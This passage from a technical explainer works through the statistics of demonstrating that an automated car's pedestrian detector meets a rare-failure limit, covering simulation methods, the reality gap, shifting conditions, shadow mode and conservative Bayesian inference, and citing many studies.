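*SCARCE* (2026) gives the number of runs needed for subset simulation, a closely related method. This number grows with the logarithm of 1/p, whereas for plain simulation it grows with 1/p. In the ideal case, subset simulation would need about 44,000 full or partial runs for the example car to reach an error of 10 percent, compared with a billion plain runs.

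The survivors of an early level may not represent every way the system can fail. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) warn in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* that subset simulation can become trapped in one region of failures and give an inaccurate probability. If the first 100 survivors all involve gusts of rain, the later levels may never include a person in dark clothes. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system tests in industry, reports that practitioners already use such methods and regard the large number of variables in a scenario as a key limitation.

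Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, chose events common enough to check against plain simulation. A car with a lidar detector changes lanes on a motorway, and the researchers estimate how often it breaks each of four traffic rules. Their error model comes from 65,500 entries in the nuScenes dataset. They started with 250 simulations and replaced the 25 safest at each stage. For comparison, they also tested the adaptive sampler from their 2022 study:

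| Rule | 100,000 plain runs | Splitting | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Don't slow traffic without cause | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 7.6 × 10⁻²² |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 |

Splitting gave estimates close to the reference values for three rules, but its estimate was seven times too high for the rule violated least often, where even the reference value is based on about five violations. Adaptive sampling gave estimates more than a thousand times too low for every rule. For the traffic-flow rule, it produced more failures as it learned while its estimate fell, which suggests that it was sampling mainly from a small group of improbable failures. The 2022 braking task was simpler, so the same sampler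 may have worked better there, but these results make its estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ hard to trust even for the simulated car.

### Searching for failures

Many simulation tools search for failures without estimating how often they occur. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies two such methods to a commercial automated truck. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle merges into the truck's lane while noise distorts the truck's estimate of its position. Both methods found failures where plain simulation found none. The researchers then looked for common patterns of noise among the failures, which can help developers decide what to repair.

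The share of failures in a search depends on how the search chose its runs. In the 2022 braking study, 77 percent of runs crashed with the fixed q and 52 percent with the adaptive one, although both tested the same car. To calculate a failure rate, engineers need the weights, which depend on the probability that the search selected each run. A search that simply tries the most promising encounter next may not define that probability.

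Counting the failures doesn't help either, because many may be duplicates. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios of which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from them only in objects that didn't affect how the car should drive. The paper also criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that the rates reflect real-world outcomes.

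A search that finds no failures does not give an upper bound on the failure rate. For example, if the search never varies the pedestrian's clothing, even thirty million encounters provide no evidence about people in dark coats. Thirty million encounters drawn at random from simulated traffic can support a bound for that traffic.

### Errors that more runs cannot remove

All of these methods estimate how often the simulated car fails. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. They point out that repeating a simulation reduces sampling error but not systematic modelling errors.

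The perception-error model in the 2022 braking study shows how large such errors can be. It was trained on individual images, so it does not capture whether a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next more likely. The estimated crash probability is so small because it is a product of separate probabilities for each frame. If the detector missed one car in a million in every frame, perhaps because of unusual paintwork, the crash probability would be at least 10⁻⁶, or 200 million times the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their model leaves out weather, time of day and reflections, and cannot produce false positives.

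Small errors in the model also grow over a run of misses. If misses are independent and the model uses a miss rate of 5 percent when the true rate is 6 percent, it will underestimate the frequency of ten-miss runs by a factor of about six. Running more simulations would reduce the sampling error but would not correct this bias. The engineers could train the model on recorded sequences and make its predictions depend on earlier misses, but they would again need data on long runs.

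Another option is to render camera images and run the real detector on them. The detector can then miss the same dark coat in frame after frame, provided the renderer reproduces whatever makes the coat hard to detect. Innes and Ramamoorthy estimate that rendering and processing the images makes simulation take about ten times as much computation. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that real and synthetic images that look alike can still produce different responses inside a network. Some newer simulators learn to reconstruct recorded drives, but a good match with the recording doesn't show that the images remain accurate once the simulated car leaves the recorded path.

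The assumed scenario frequencies affect the result just as directly. If the lane in the BMW example is blocked ten times as often as assumed, the injury rate is ten times as high. Conditions can also be correlated. Werling and colleagues explain that rain both shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance. A simulator that draws the two distances independently will produce too few encounters in which both are unfavourable, and will underestimate the risk. The frequencies have to come from field data, which may not represent future driving.

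### Comparing simulated and recorded results

Engineers can compare a simulator with reality at several stages, from sensor data to collisions. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, 96 compared the car's driving behaviour, 37 compared its physical motion, and 34 compared safety outcomes such as collisions. Only three studies made all four comparisons. A close match between simulated and real images is weak evidence about collisions unless someone has also checked how differences in the images affect detection and braking.

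Paired tests are the most direct comparison, because the car faces the same encounter in simulation and in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting separately how often the car passes only in simulation, which can create false confidence, and how often it passes only in reality, which causes false alarms. Overall agreement is useless for rare events. If the example car just meets its limit, a simulator that never produces a run of ten misses will still match the real result in all but one of ten million encounters.

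Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use paired tests to improve estimates of real-world performance. They start with the average from real drives and correct it with a large number of extra simulated drives:

estimate = real average − β × (simulated average on the paired drives − simulated average on the extra drives).

The factor β depends on how closely the simulated and real results agree. The estimate of the average distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections used 138 pairs of real and simulated drives, plus 781 additional simulated drives. The correction reduced the variance of this estimate by 82.9 percent. Matching that variance with real drives alone would have taken 807 of them. In a test with a walking robot, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and the correction barely reduced the variance.

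This method estimates averages, and its developers leave extreme risks to future work. It cannot help the example car if none of the paired real drives contains a run of ten misses. All the real results are then zero, so β and the estimate are also zero, whatever happens in the simulator.

The engineers can, however, compare shorter runs, which are much more common. Take the earlier example in which people in dark clothes cause 1 percent of runs but almost all of the long ones. A simulator that ignores the difference between pedestrians and uses the average probability of another miss after the first, 0.31, would compare with the road as follows:

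| Length of run | Expected number in 1,000 recorded runs | Expected number in 1,000 simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 307 | 307 |
| At least 3 | 99 | 94 |
| At least 5 | 17 | 9 |
| At least 10 | 8 | 0.02 |

The simulator looks accurate for runs of two or three misses but not for runs of ten. The engineers would notice this problem because the difficult pedestrians cause one run in 100. If they caused only one in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 recorded runs would probably include none of those runs. A simulator fitted to that sample would produce about a fifth of the true number of ten-miss runs, and comparing its output with the recorded runs would not reveal the shortfall.

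The engineers can more easily validate how the car responds to a run of misses, because they can cause one. Werling and colleagues recommend comparing a selection of simulated cases with the behaviour of the actual vehicle. On a test track with a dummy pedestrian, the engineers of the example car could suppress ten detections in a row and measure whether it stops where the simulator predicted. This would support their estimate of how many runs end in a collision, but not their estimate of how often runs occur. The virtual tests of Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, have a similar limit. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, its protocol requires physical checks but allows simulations with idealised perception, so a good result doesn't show that the detector works.

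The engineers could test the simulator by comparing its predicted rate of runs with the recorded rate for an older detector that fails more often. If that detector produces one run per 1,000 hours, 30,000 recorded hours will contain about 30, enough to measure the rate to within roughly 18 percent. Agreement would support the simulator at that failure rate. The new detector is supposed to fail a thousand times less often, and its remaining failures may have different causes. UNECE guidelines on virtual testing recommend that manufacturers justify any extrapolation beyond the scenarios they used for validation. The engineers would therefore have to show that the simulator reproduces the causes of the new detector's failures, although they may never have recorded such a failure.

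## Whether the recorded driving represents the driving to come

A measured event rate is an average over the conditions in which the cars drove, and it applies only to the software they were running. Suppose the example detector produces 10⁻⁷ runs of misses per hour in clear weather and 5 × 10⁻⁵ in heavy rain. If it rains heavily for 1 percent of the driving time, the overall rate is

0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

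which is within the limit of 10⁻⁶. In a city where it rains heavily for 10 percent of the time, the same detector has a rate of

0.90 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.10 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

five times the limit. The detector stops meeting the limit once heavy rain takes up more than about 1.8 percent of the time, so an unusually wet year could be enough.

### How far the bound moves when the mix changes

In practice the engineers don't know the two rates. If they have passed the Poisson test for zero events, they know only that no run occurred in 3.0 million hours, of which perhaps 30,000 were rainy. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out what can be concluded from such a record when the mix of conditions changes. Their paper is mainly about nuclear protection systems, but one version of their result applies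 to hours of operation.

Let λᵢ be the event rate in condition i and tᵢ the hours driven in it. The chance of a test without events is e^(−Σλᵢtᵢ), so with 95 percent confidence

Σ λᵢtᵢ ≤ 3.0.

This limits the total but allows any division between the conditions. In the worst case, all the events belong to the condition that had the least testing relative to its share pᵢ of future driving. The bound on the overall rate is therefore

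3.0 × (largest value of pᵢ/tᵢ).

If the future mix matches the test, pᵢ/tᵢ is the same for every condition and the bound is one run per million hours, as before. If heavy rain rises from 1 to 10 percent of the hours, the bound becomes 3.0 × 0.1/30,000, or one run per 100,000 hours. The 3.0 million hours then give the same bound as 300,000 hours driven in the new mix.

The engineers can prepare for this by driving another 270,000 hours in heavy rain, which adds 9 percent to the total driving. If no events occur, the bound of one per million holds for any share of heavy rain up to 10 percent. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests, but only six belong to the rarest of five classes of demand. If that class makes up 10.2 percent of real demands instead of 0.2 percent, the bound on the failure probability rises from 0.001 to 0.04. If the system also passes 300 extra tests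 in that class, the same shift no longer weakens the bound.

Extra driving of this kind helps only with conditions the engineers have thought of. It also requires the failure rate within each condition to stay the same, which it may not if a condition such as "heavy rain" includes both a bright afternoon shower and a night-time storm.

### Separate estimates for each situation

The engineers could keep a separate failure rate for each set of conditions and combine the rates according to the mix of conditions they expect. They would need a record of the conditions and the software version for all of the driving. Salako and Muhammad give the example of city driving by day on a dry road, at a junction with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with software version 5.2. They point to a US field study that recorded vehicle data ten times per second, along with video that analysts later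 used to label the weather and lighting.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, develop this idea into a method for updating estimates as field data arrive. They divide the operational design domain into situations, each a combination such as rain, strong wind and night. For each situation, CUBICS keeps a count of successes and failures. With its neutral starting assumption, the estimates are

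expected success rate = (successes + 1) / (observations + 2),

uncertainty u = 2 / (observations + 2).

With no observations, the expected success rate is 0.5 and the uncertainty u is 1. As observations accumulate, u shrinks. If the situation is uncertain, CUBICS divides each observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if a failure occurs when the estimated probability of rain is 0.8, the rainy situation receives 0.8 of a failure and the dry one 0.2. The overall estimate weights each situation by how often it is expected to occur, and includes the uncertainty about both the success rates and the frequencies.

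In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true values over 5,000 cycles. Herd and colleagues then tested YOLOv12, an object detector, on the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K, a public collection of driving images. Every labelled person counted as one trial:

| Conditions | People found | People missed | Expected share found | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
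| All, pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure describes clear days well but does not show the poor result in fog. When Herd and colleagues combined the separate estimates, they again obtained 65.3 percent, because the weights came from the same images, but the uncertainty was 21 times that of the pooled figure. The two estimates of the expected share would differ only if engineers applied them to a different mix of conditions.

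The foggy result is already fairly strong evidence of a weakness, although Herd and colleagues treat it mainly as a reason to collect more data. If the detector found 65 percent of people in fog, it would find five or fewer of 22 independent people only about six times in 100,000. The evidence is weaker if the 22 people come from a handful of images, since one dense patch of fog could then hide several of them.

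Wrong weather labels can also distort the estimate for a small category. Herd and colleagues simulated this by moving clear-day results into other situations, and concluded that it mainly makes the separate estimates less useful without causing overconfidence. But their formulas suggest a more serious problem for rare situations. If a tenth of the clear-day observations were mislabeled as foggy, the expected share found in the foggy category would rise from 25 to 63 percent, while u would fall from 0.083 to less than 0.005. The estimate would be far too high, and the low u would make it look well supported.

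### The price of splitting the data

The test counted every person in every image, including distant and partly hidden ones, so its miss rates are little evidence of how often the detector would miss someone close to the car ten times in a row. The test does show how few examples there are of rare combinations of conditions. Only 22 of almost 25,000 people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. The detector missed the only truck on a foggy night, and CUBICS gave an expected success rate of 33 percent with an uncertainty of 0.67, an estimate that comes mostly from the starting assumption.

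The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are combined. For a car that parks itself, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) lists two levels of vehicle lighting, five of surrounding light, three of rain, five of fog, three of snow and three of speed. That makes 1,350 combinations, some of them impossible, without counting differences in traffic or clothing. Spread evenly, 3.0 million hours would give each combination about 2,200 hours, enough to show only that the rate in that situation is below one run per 740 hours.

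The engineers could still claim one run per million hours overall if the future mix of situations matched the test. But they couldn't show that the detector meets the limit in each situation separately. That would take 3.0 million hours in heavy rain alone. With heavy rain in 1 percent of driving hours, the fleet of 1,000 cars would need about a hundred years of ordinary driving to collect that many.

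Allowing a higher rate in rare conditions makes more sense. If 1 percent of driving is in rain, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ in rain uses only half of the overall limit, and demonstrating it takes 60,000 hours of driving in rain without an event. The detector's true rate would have to be considerably lower than that for it to have a good chance of passing. If it failed, the manufacturer could remove heavy rain from the operational design domain by keeping the cars off the road in those conditions.

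### New places and new road users

A fixed list of situations becomes outdated as traffic changes. Suppose riders of electric scooters make up 0.1 percent of the example car's ten encounters per hour, and the detector produces a run of misses in one of every 100,000 encounters with them. These encounters cause 10⁻⁷ runs per hour. If a rental company opens in the city and the riders' share rises to 2 percent, they alone cause 2 × 10⁻⁶ runs per hour, twice the limit for the whole system. If the engineers classify their data only by weather and lighting, the new data will fall into the old categories and slowly raise the rate in all of them. CUBICS gives old and new observations equal weight, so a long good record would hide the change for some time. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their overall estimate cannot cover conditions nobody has listed. Unlisted scenarios leave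 the same gap in a risk budget.

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in the field because developers can't foresee every situation. If the data show that a design assumption was wrong and the risk is higher than expected, the manufacturer should reassess and update the system, and in severe cases ground the fleet until it has solved the problem. ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI in road vehicles, also includes processes for monitoring a system's performance throughout its life.

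Counting events is a slow way to notice such a change. The fleet of 1,000 cars drives 8,000 hours a day. If heavy rain rises from 1 to 10 percent of driving hours, runs will go from about one every seven months to about one every 25 days. Even if the engineers notice every run, the rainy season may end before they have seen three. But they can measure the share of rainy hours or scooter riders within days and calculate the effect on the bound before any event occurs.

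### What carries over to a new version

Retraining changes the detector, so the count of event-free hours has to start again. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says that reusing data from older versions of a learned component is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain how the model reaches its outputs. But engineers usually know something about a new version, and they often have reason to believe that it is at least as good as the last one.

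Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how much that belief is worth. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which asks engineers to state only the beliefs they can justify, then finds the worst result compatible with those beliefs. Suppose the old version is known to fail on a fraction p of demands, and the engineers have confidence c that the new one is no worse. The expected failure probability of the new version can then be as high as

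1 − (1 − p)c.

If the old version fails with probability p = 0.001 and the engineers have confidence c = 0.9 that the new version is no worse, the new version's failure probability could be as high as about 0.10, a hundred times that of the old version. The engineers allow a 10 percent chance that the new version is worse, and they have stated nothing that rules out its failing every time in that case.

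A few successful tests remove most of this pessimism. If the engineers are 99 percent sure that the old version's failure probability was at most 0.001, ten successful tests of the new version reduce its worst-case failure probability to 0.005, and a thousand reduce it to 0.00104. More tests will not bring it below 0.001, because the cautious calculation gives no weight to lower failure probabilities.

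Littlewood and colleagues also warn that a common shortcut can be too optimistic. Engineers who are certain that the new version is better might start from their estimate for the old one, expecting this to be cautious. But tests quickly expose very bad software, while mediocre software often passes. If the changes have turned what might have been a very bad version into a mediocre one, a successful test is weaker evidence than before. For one of the paper's starting estimates, the shortcut gives an expected failure probability of 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ after 100,000 successful demands, while the worst case is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵.

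A stronger belief allows more reuse. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, consider what they call unconditional improvement: with probability φ (phi), the new version is no worse than the old one, however good the old one was. If the old version has a very long record without failures, the confidence that the new one meets a limit p after n successful demands is at least

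φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

Here ε is a stricter limit that the engineers have some confidence each version meets. If each hour counts as a demand for the example car, with p = 10⁻⁶, ε = 10⁻⁷ and φ = 0.9, the engineers start with 90 percent confidence and reach 95 percent after about 830,000 event-free hours with the new version, instead of 3.0 million. However, this confidence is a degree of belief and depends on the chosen values in a way that the Poisson test does not.

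The words "however good the old one was" matter because, if we believe only that the new version is probably better, a longer good record can eventually reduce confidence in the new version. The record suggests that the old version was excellent, and an excellent version is the one most likely to be better than its replacement.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor, so that the new system fails only in cases where the old one also failed. Retraining does not ensure this, because it can change the network's response to any image, including images that are not in the old recordings.

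The same kind of reasoning can apply when the driving conditions change but the software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14 percent of the colder half of the year and 9 percent of the warmer half, so they assume a 90 percent probability that the car is at least as safe in the warmer months. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios, the winter record raises the confidence that the car meets the target of one failure per 1,000 scenarios from 84 to about 90 percent, and further winter driving adds little. The frequencies make the assumed 90 percent probability plausible but don't determine it,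 and the target is far looser than one run in ten million encounters.

### Reweighting old tests and measuring distance

If the engineers know the new mix, they can reweight their old results in the same way as they corrected a simulation with importance sampling. Suppose the fleet's 3.0 million hours include two runs of misses, both during the 30,000 hours of heavy rain. For a city with 10 percent rain, the estimate is

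0.1 × 2/30,000 ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

ten times the rate they measured. The estimate depends on just two events, so its 95 percent upper bound is about three times as high. Reweighting also assumes that rain affects the detector equally in both cities. If people in the new city wear dark raincoats and those in the old one carried bright umbrellas, the detector may do worse there in the same rain. And no weight can correct for snow if the old recordings contain none.

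The new mix is itself an estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares a set of test scenarios with the expected conditions of use, by categories such as weather and type of road. The result is a range instead of a single score because limited data leave the true conditions uncertain. A good result applies only to the chosen categories, so the test scenarios could match the expected conditions in weather and roads but differ in how people dress.

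Other methods compare the images directly, without categories. One of them, SafeML, checks whether a network's input resembles its training data. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a simulated convoy of vehicles that read traffic signs. The software measures the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which one set of values must shift to become the other. If three training pixels have brightness 100, 120 and 140 and three new ones have 90, 110 and 130, the distance is 10. The software then draws random samples and counts how often their distance from the training data is at least as large. If this happens at most 1 percent of the time in any of the three colour channels, the software marks the image as unreliable and the vehicle switches to a simpler driving mode.

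This approach assumes that unfamiliar images are the ones the network gets wrong, which is often untrue for a pedestrian detector. A person 190 pixels tall and 70 wide fills about 1.3 percent of a one-megapixel image, so a dark coat hardly changes the overall colours, while a harmless orange sunset changes them a lot. The 1 percent threshold would also mark some ordinary images by chance, one every few seconds at 20 frames per second. A distance also can't be converted into an event rate. Engineers can use it to see that their old test may no longer apply, but they need new labelled data to measure the new rate.

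### Events that nobody notices

The bounds in this section assume that the engineers notice every run of misses, but most field recordings have no labels that would reveal one.

Labels can also be wrong. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports a review of the KITTI road images that found 1,567 pedestrians where the original labels had 896. The errors amounted to between 4 and 76 percent of the original number, depending on how certain the reviewers had to be and how small a figure they counted. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) also finds missing boxes, badly placed boxes and wrong classes in KITTI, mostly for small objects. Small figures are usually far away, so these errors matter less for a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. But the test records no miss if both the labeller and the detector overlook someone.

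A second sensor can supply the reference instead, but it tends to miss the same objects. In Cao and colleagues' comparison of camera and lidar detectors, the lidar detector missed 15.6 percent of all objects within ten metres, but 28 percent of those that the camera detector missed. Engineers who checked the camera against the lidar and corrected their count with the 15.6 percent figure would therefore still underestimate the camera's misses.

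The correction itself is simple. If the engineers notice each event with probability q, the events they notice occur at a rate of qλ. After T hours in which they notice none, they can say with 95 percent confidence that qλ is below 3.0/T, so

λ < 3.0 / (qT).

If they notice only half of all events, the bound doubles, and they need 6.0 million hours to support the example claim.

They also have to measure q. If the checking process finds 15 of 30 known runs, the best estimate of q is 0.5, but they can say with 95 percent confidence only that q is above 0.34. The bound then nearly triples, and the chance that at least one of the two statements is wrong may be as high as 10 percent.

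The value of q can also change with the weather. Suppose the checks find 90 percent of runs in clear weather but only 20 percent in heavy rain. With the event rates from the start of this section, they find 32 percent of all runs in the dry city, where it rains 1 percent of the time, and 21 percent in the wet city, where it rains 10 percent of the time. A correction measured in the dry city would therefore be too small for the wet one.

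### Shadow mode

Manufacturers can collect far more driving by running the new detector in customers' cars without letting it control anything, which is known as shadow mode. According to *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023), Tesla was the first company to explicitly propose using shadow mode to select data from mass-produced cars. A million cars each driving an hour a day would complete 3.0 million hours in three days, and a miss by the new detector would endanger nobody. But all of that driving would take place in a single week's weather, so the engineers would still have to spread the test over the year.

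At one megabyte per frame, an hour of video from the example camera takes up 72 gigabytes. The cars can't send all of it back, so software in the car has to choose which clips to keep. It can compare the new system with the human driver and save a clip when the driver brakes but the detector has reported nothing. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes the driver's decisions as a source of training signals for shadow mode. Other triggers for saving a clip include unusual speeds and sudden turns.

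Many misses don't set off these triggers. If the detector misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, and the driver never brakes, the car has no disagreement to record. The same is true if the driver doesn't see the pedestrian either. Suppose drivers brake during only one in five runs of misses and the cars have no other trigger. Then q is at most 0.2, and the engineers need at least 15 million hours without a recorded run to support the example claim.

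As in any recording of a human driver, the driver's early braking can also make the system look safer than it would be on its own. Practitioners quoted in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) say that without feedback from the system's actions, it is hard to measure how perception errors affect the rest of the vehicle. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) therefore places this kind of "silent testing" before tests on a closed track, where the system controls the car. If the detector performs differently on the track, the engineers should look for an interaction between components that the silent test could not reveal.

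The engineers could also save some driving at random to find out what the triggers fail to catch. Keeping one hour in every thousand would give them 3,000 hours to label from the 3.0 million. If the detector missed someone for at least three frames in a row once every ten hours, the sample would contain about 300 such runs, enough to measure what share of them the triggers caught. But if the detector just met the limit of one run of ten misses per million hours, the sample would have only a 0.3 percent chance of containing one of these longer runs. The engineers would therefore have to assume that the triggers catch long runs at least as often as short ones.

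## From a confidence level to a safety case

Suppose the example fleet has driven 3.0 million hours without a run of ten misses, and the engineers have ruled out every problem described so far. They can state with 95 percent confidence that the detector produces fewer than one such run per million hours. The test alone doesn't show that the detector has a 95 percent chance of meeting the limit, though a manager deciding whether to sell the car may interpret the result that way.

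### Confidence and belief

The 95 percent confidence level means that a detector whose failure rate is at or above the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. The probability that a detector that passes has a failure rate below the limit also depends on how common such detectors are among those tested.

Suppose 1,000 companies each submit one detector. The good detectors have a failure rate one tenth of the limit and pass 74 percent of the time. The bad ones have a failure rate just over the limit and pass 5 percent of the time.

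| Good detectors among the 1,000 | Good ones that pass | Bad ones that pass | Share of passing detectors that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 | 48 | 44% |
| 500 | 371 | 25 | 94% |
| 900 | 667 | 5 | 99% |

All three rows use the same test and confidence level. To calculate the probability that their own detector meets the limit, the engineers need a prior, which is what they believed about the detector's event rate before the test. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the test result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues stress that confidence in a test and belief in a claim have radically different meanings, although people base decisions on both.

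A complete prior is hard to state because it must give a probability for every possible event rate. Engineers often choose a mathematically convenient curve, which may include assumptions they could not defend. Those assumptions strongly affect the result when a test produces few or no events, which is why Jeffreys' prior could shorten the driving test so much.

### The cost of a small doubt

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, asked what follows if an expert states only one belief. They were examining an informal habit in safety assessment, in which an expert who is very confident in a strong claim makes a weaker one and treats it as certain. Similar reasoning appeared during the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The reactor's shutdown software had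 a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. The regulators finally accepted one in 1,000, partly because the reactor also had a simpler hardware protection system.

Suppose the expert believes with probability 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y, and will say nothing more. As in the earlier calculation for replaced software, the worst case is a failure probability of exactly y if the belief is right and certain failure if it is wrong. The expected failure probability is then

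(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

For the example car, let each hour count as one demand, with x = 0.05 and y = 10⁻⁶:

0.05 + 0.000001 − 0.00000005 ≈ 0.05.

Engineers who are 95 percent sure that the detector meets its limit would have to allow for a run of misses in one hour out of every twenty. Nearly all of that rate comes from the 5 percent doubt, so meeting a limit a thousand times stricter with the same confidence would barely change it. To bring the expected rate down to one per million hours, they would need to reduce their doubt to less than one in a million.

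Taken literally, this is unfair to a car that has already been on the road, because a detector that failed every hour would not get through a single day of testing. Bishop and colleagues therefore also calculate the worst case after a number of successful demands. The most damaging possibility is then a system that is bad enough to matter but good enough to have passed so far. Their formula gives these values for the example car:

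| Event-free hours after the engineers state their belief | Worst-case expected runs per million hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 20 |
| 19,000 | 2 |
| 3.0 million | 1.01 |

The fleet of 1,000 cars would complete 19,000 hours in less than three days. But the engineers must have a reason for their 95 percent belief that doesn't come from those hours, or they would be counting the same evidence twice. As before, more driving cannot bring the worst case below y.

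In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) propose a milder version, in which assessors replace certain failure with the worst rate they consider plausible. In their example, an assessor is 99 percent sure of a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ and certain that it is no worse than 10⁻³. The expected value is still about 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the claim. If the engineers of the example car are certain that the detector produces no more than one run per 1,000 hours, their 5 percent doubt gives an expected 51 runs per million hours. The original formula exaggerates the problem, but even in the milder version the doubt adds far more to the expected rate than the bound does.

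Past safety assessments also give some reason to take the doubt seriously. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini mention the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as systems whose assessments turned out to be badly wrong. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) says that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents will be very rare are often wrong, and adds that human wickedness is not the point. Hours with no recorded event reduce the doubt only if someone would have noticed an event.

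A company can respond by putting a few new cars on the road and adding more as the record grows. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* summarises an argument that this "confidence bootstrapping" is inevitable, because safety claims have a real chance of being wrong. The table shows how it limits the risk. If the fleet never drives more hours in one stage than in all earlier stages together, the 5 percent doubt adds at most about 0.02 expected runs to each stage after the first. If a run occurs, the company can stop while only a few cars are on the road.

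### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao, Salako and colleagues apply conservative Bayesian inference, the method behind these worst cases, to road testing. The assessor states two things:

- a probability θ (theta) that the vehicle already meets an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the limit p that the test is meant to support
- a lowest conceivable failure rate, for example 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect.

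Many priors fit these two statements, and the method again uses the worst one. If no failures occur, the driving needed for a 95 percent belief in the limit p is about

ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

In the paper's main example, the limit is the death rate of human drivers in the United States and the goal is a hundredth of that rate. An assessor who is 90 percent sure that the cars meet the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. An assessor who is 10 percent sure needs 476 million.

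For the example car, suppose the goal is one run per ten million hours, ten times better than the limit:

| Belief that the detector meets the goal | Event-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 0.83 million |

The engineers need less driving than the ordinary test requires only if they start out more than about 56 percent confident that the system meets the goal. Because they have stated no belief about failure rates below the goal, no amount of driving will support a stricter claim than the goal.

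A single run of misses removes the advantage. With a 90 percent belief and a lowest conceivable rate of 10⁻¹⁵, the same theorem then requires about 21 million hours, whereas the ordinary test requires 4.7 million if the engineers planned for one run. The theorem's requirement is so high because, under the cautious calculation, a detector that meets the goal would almost never produce a run, so one run is strong evidence that the detector is bad. Setting the lowest conceivable rate at 10⁻⁹ instead reduces the requirement to 7.7 million hours, although this choice made no difference while the record was clean.

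Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that the most conservative prior for one claim is not the most conservative for another. If an engineer finds the prior that gives the least confidence in a bound and then uses it to calculate the expected event rate, the result may be optimistic.

The method also assumes that failures are independent. In their later paper on operational data, Salako and Muhammad allow for some doubt about this. In their example, the worst-case confidence first rises as failure-free decisions accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long record without failures could mean that the system is good or that conditions stayed easy.

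Most of the saving depends on where the 90 percent comes from. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, experience with similar systems, and above all the verification of simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning. Verifying such a subsystem may justify a strong belief about collisions, but again not about runs of misses.

### The limits described in 1993

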